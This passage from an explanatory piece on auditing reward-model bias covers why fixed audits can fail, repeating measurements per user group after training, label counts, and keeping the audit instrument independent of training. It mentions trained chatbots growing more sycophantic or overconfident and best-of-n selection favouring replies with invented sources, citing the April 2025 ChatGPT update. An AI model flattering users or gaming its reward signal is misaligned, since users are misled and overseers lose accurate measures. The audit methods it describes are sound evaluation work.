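The theorem concerns four chatbots that differ only in their starting behavior. The audit set, the true quality of its replies, the scores and the strength of training are the same for all four. Training improves the first cleanly, improves the second but also changes another bias, shifts the third to another bias without improving it, and lowers the quality of the fourth without such a shift. This proves that fixed audits can fail, not that they usually do. The theorem does not apply to an auditor who uses information about the starting chatbot.

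Even when the starting chatbot is known, scores based only on rankings also don't measure the scale of a reward model's rewards. Doubling every reward leaves the rankings unchanged but has the same effect on training as doubling s. In the agreement example with P = 55%, doubling s from 5 to 10 raised agreement from 54% to 76%.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that an auditor can distinguish the four outcomes by measuring what the chatbot produces after training. The auditor compares a version trained on the old scores with one trained on the corrected scores, checking true quality and every other bias of concern. The researchers recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and repeating the test with at least two starting models. They reviewed 30 published works on reducing reward bias, and none reported enough evidence to certify a clean improvement. Twelve measured an improvement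 in the trained model's outputs but did not check for changes in other biases.

This test assumes that the auditor can measure true quality, and it covers only the biases on the auditor's list. It also compares averages, so if overconfidence rises for one group of users and falls equally for another, the overall figure will not change.

### Measuring again after training

An auditor should therefore repeat the independent measurement on the trained model, separately for each group. The auditor draws a new random sample of each group's prompts, collects the model's replies and gets trusted labels for them. If a language-model judge grades the remaining replies, the auditor should also measure the judge's error rates again.

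Repeating the audit requires more labels. With the judge from the earlier example, detecting a 10-point gap between two groups took about 230 labels per group. Detecting whether training had widened the gap by 10 points would take about 460 per group both before and after training, because the comparison includes the sampling error of two audits. Using the same prompts both times can reduce that number.

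Before training, an auditor can preview its effect on errors by generating several replies to each prompt and labeling only the one the reward model scores highest. For example, if 1% of a chatbot's replies contain an invented source and the reward model always scores those replies highest, a random sample of 230 replies would include about two. If the auditor instead picks the top-scoring reply out of 16 for each prompt, about 15% of the selected replies will contain an invented source.

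The instrument also has to be one that training did not use. Otherwise, any bias it shares with the reward signal (the coefficient λ) will inflate the measured improvement, as may have happened with thumbs-up ratings in the April 2025 ChatGPT update. An instrument can lose its independence if developers repeatedly use it to choose among model versions, since they will tend to pick versions that benefit from its errors. Developers can avoid this by reserving one panel or set of tests for the final audit and using others during development.
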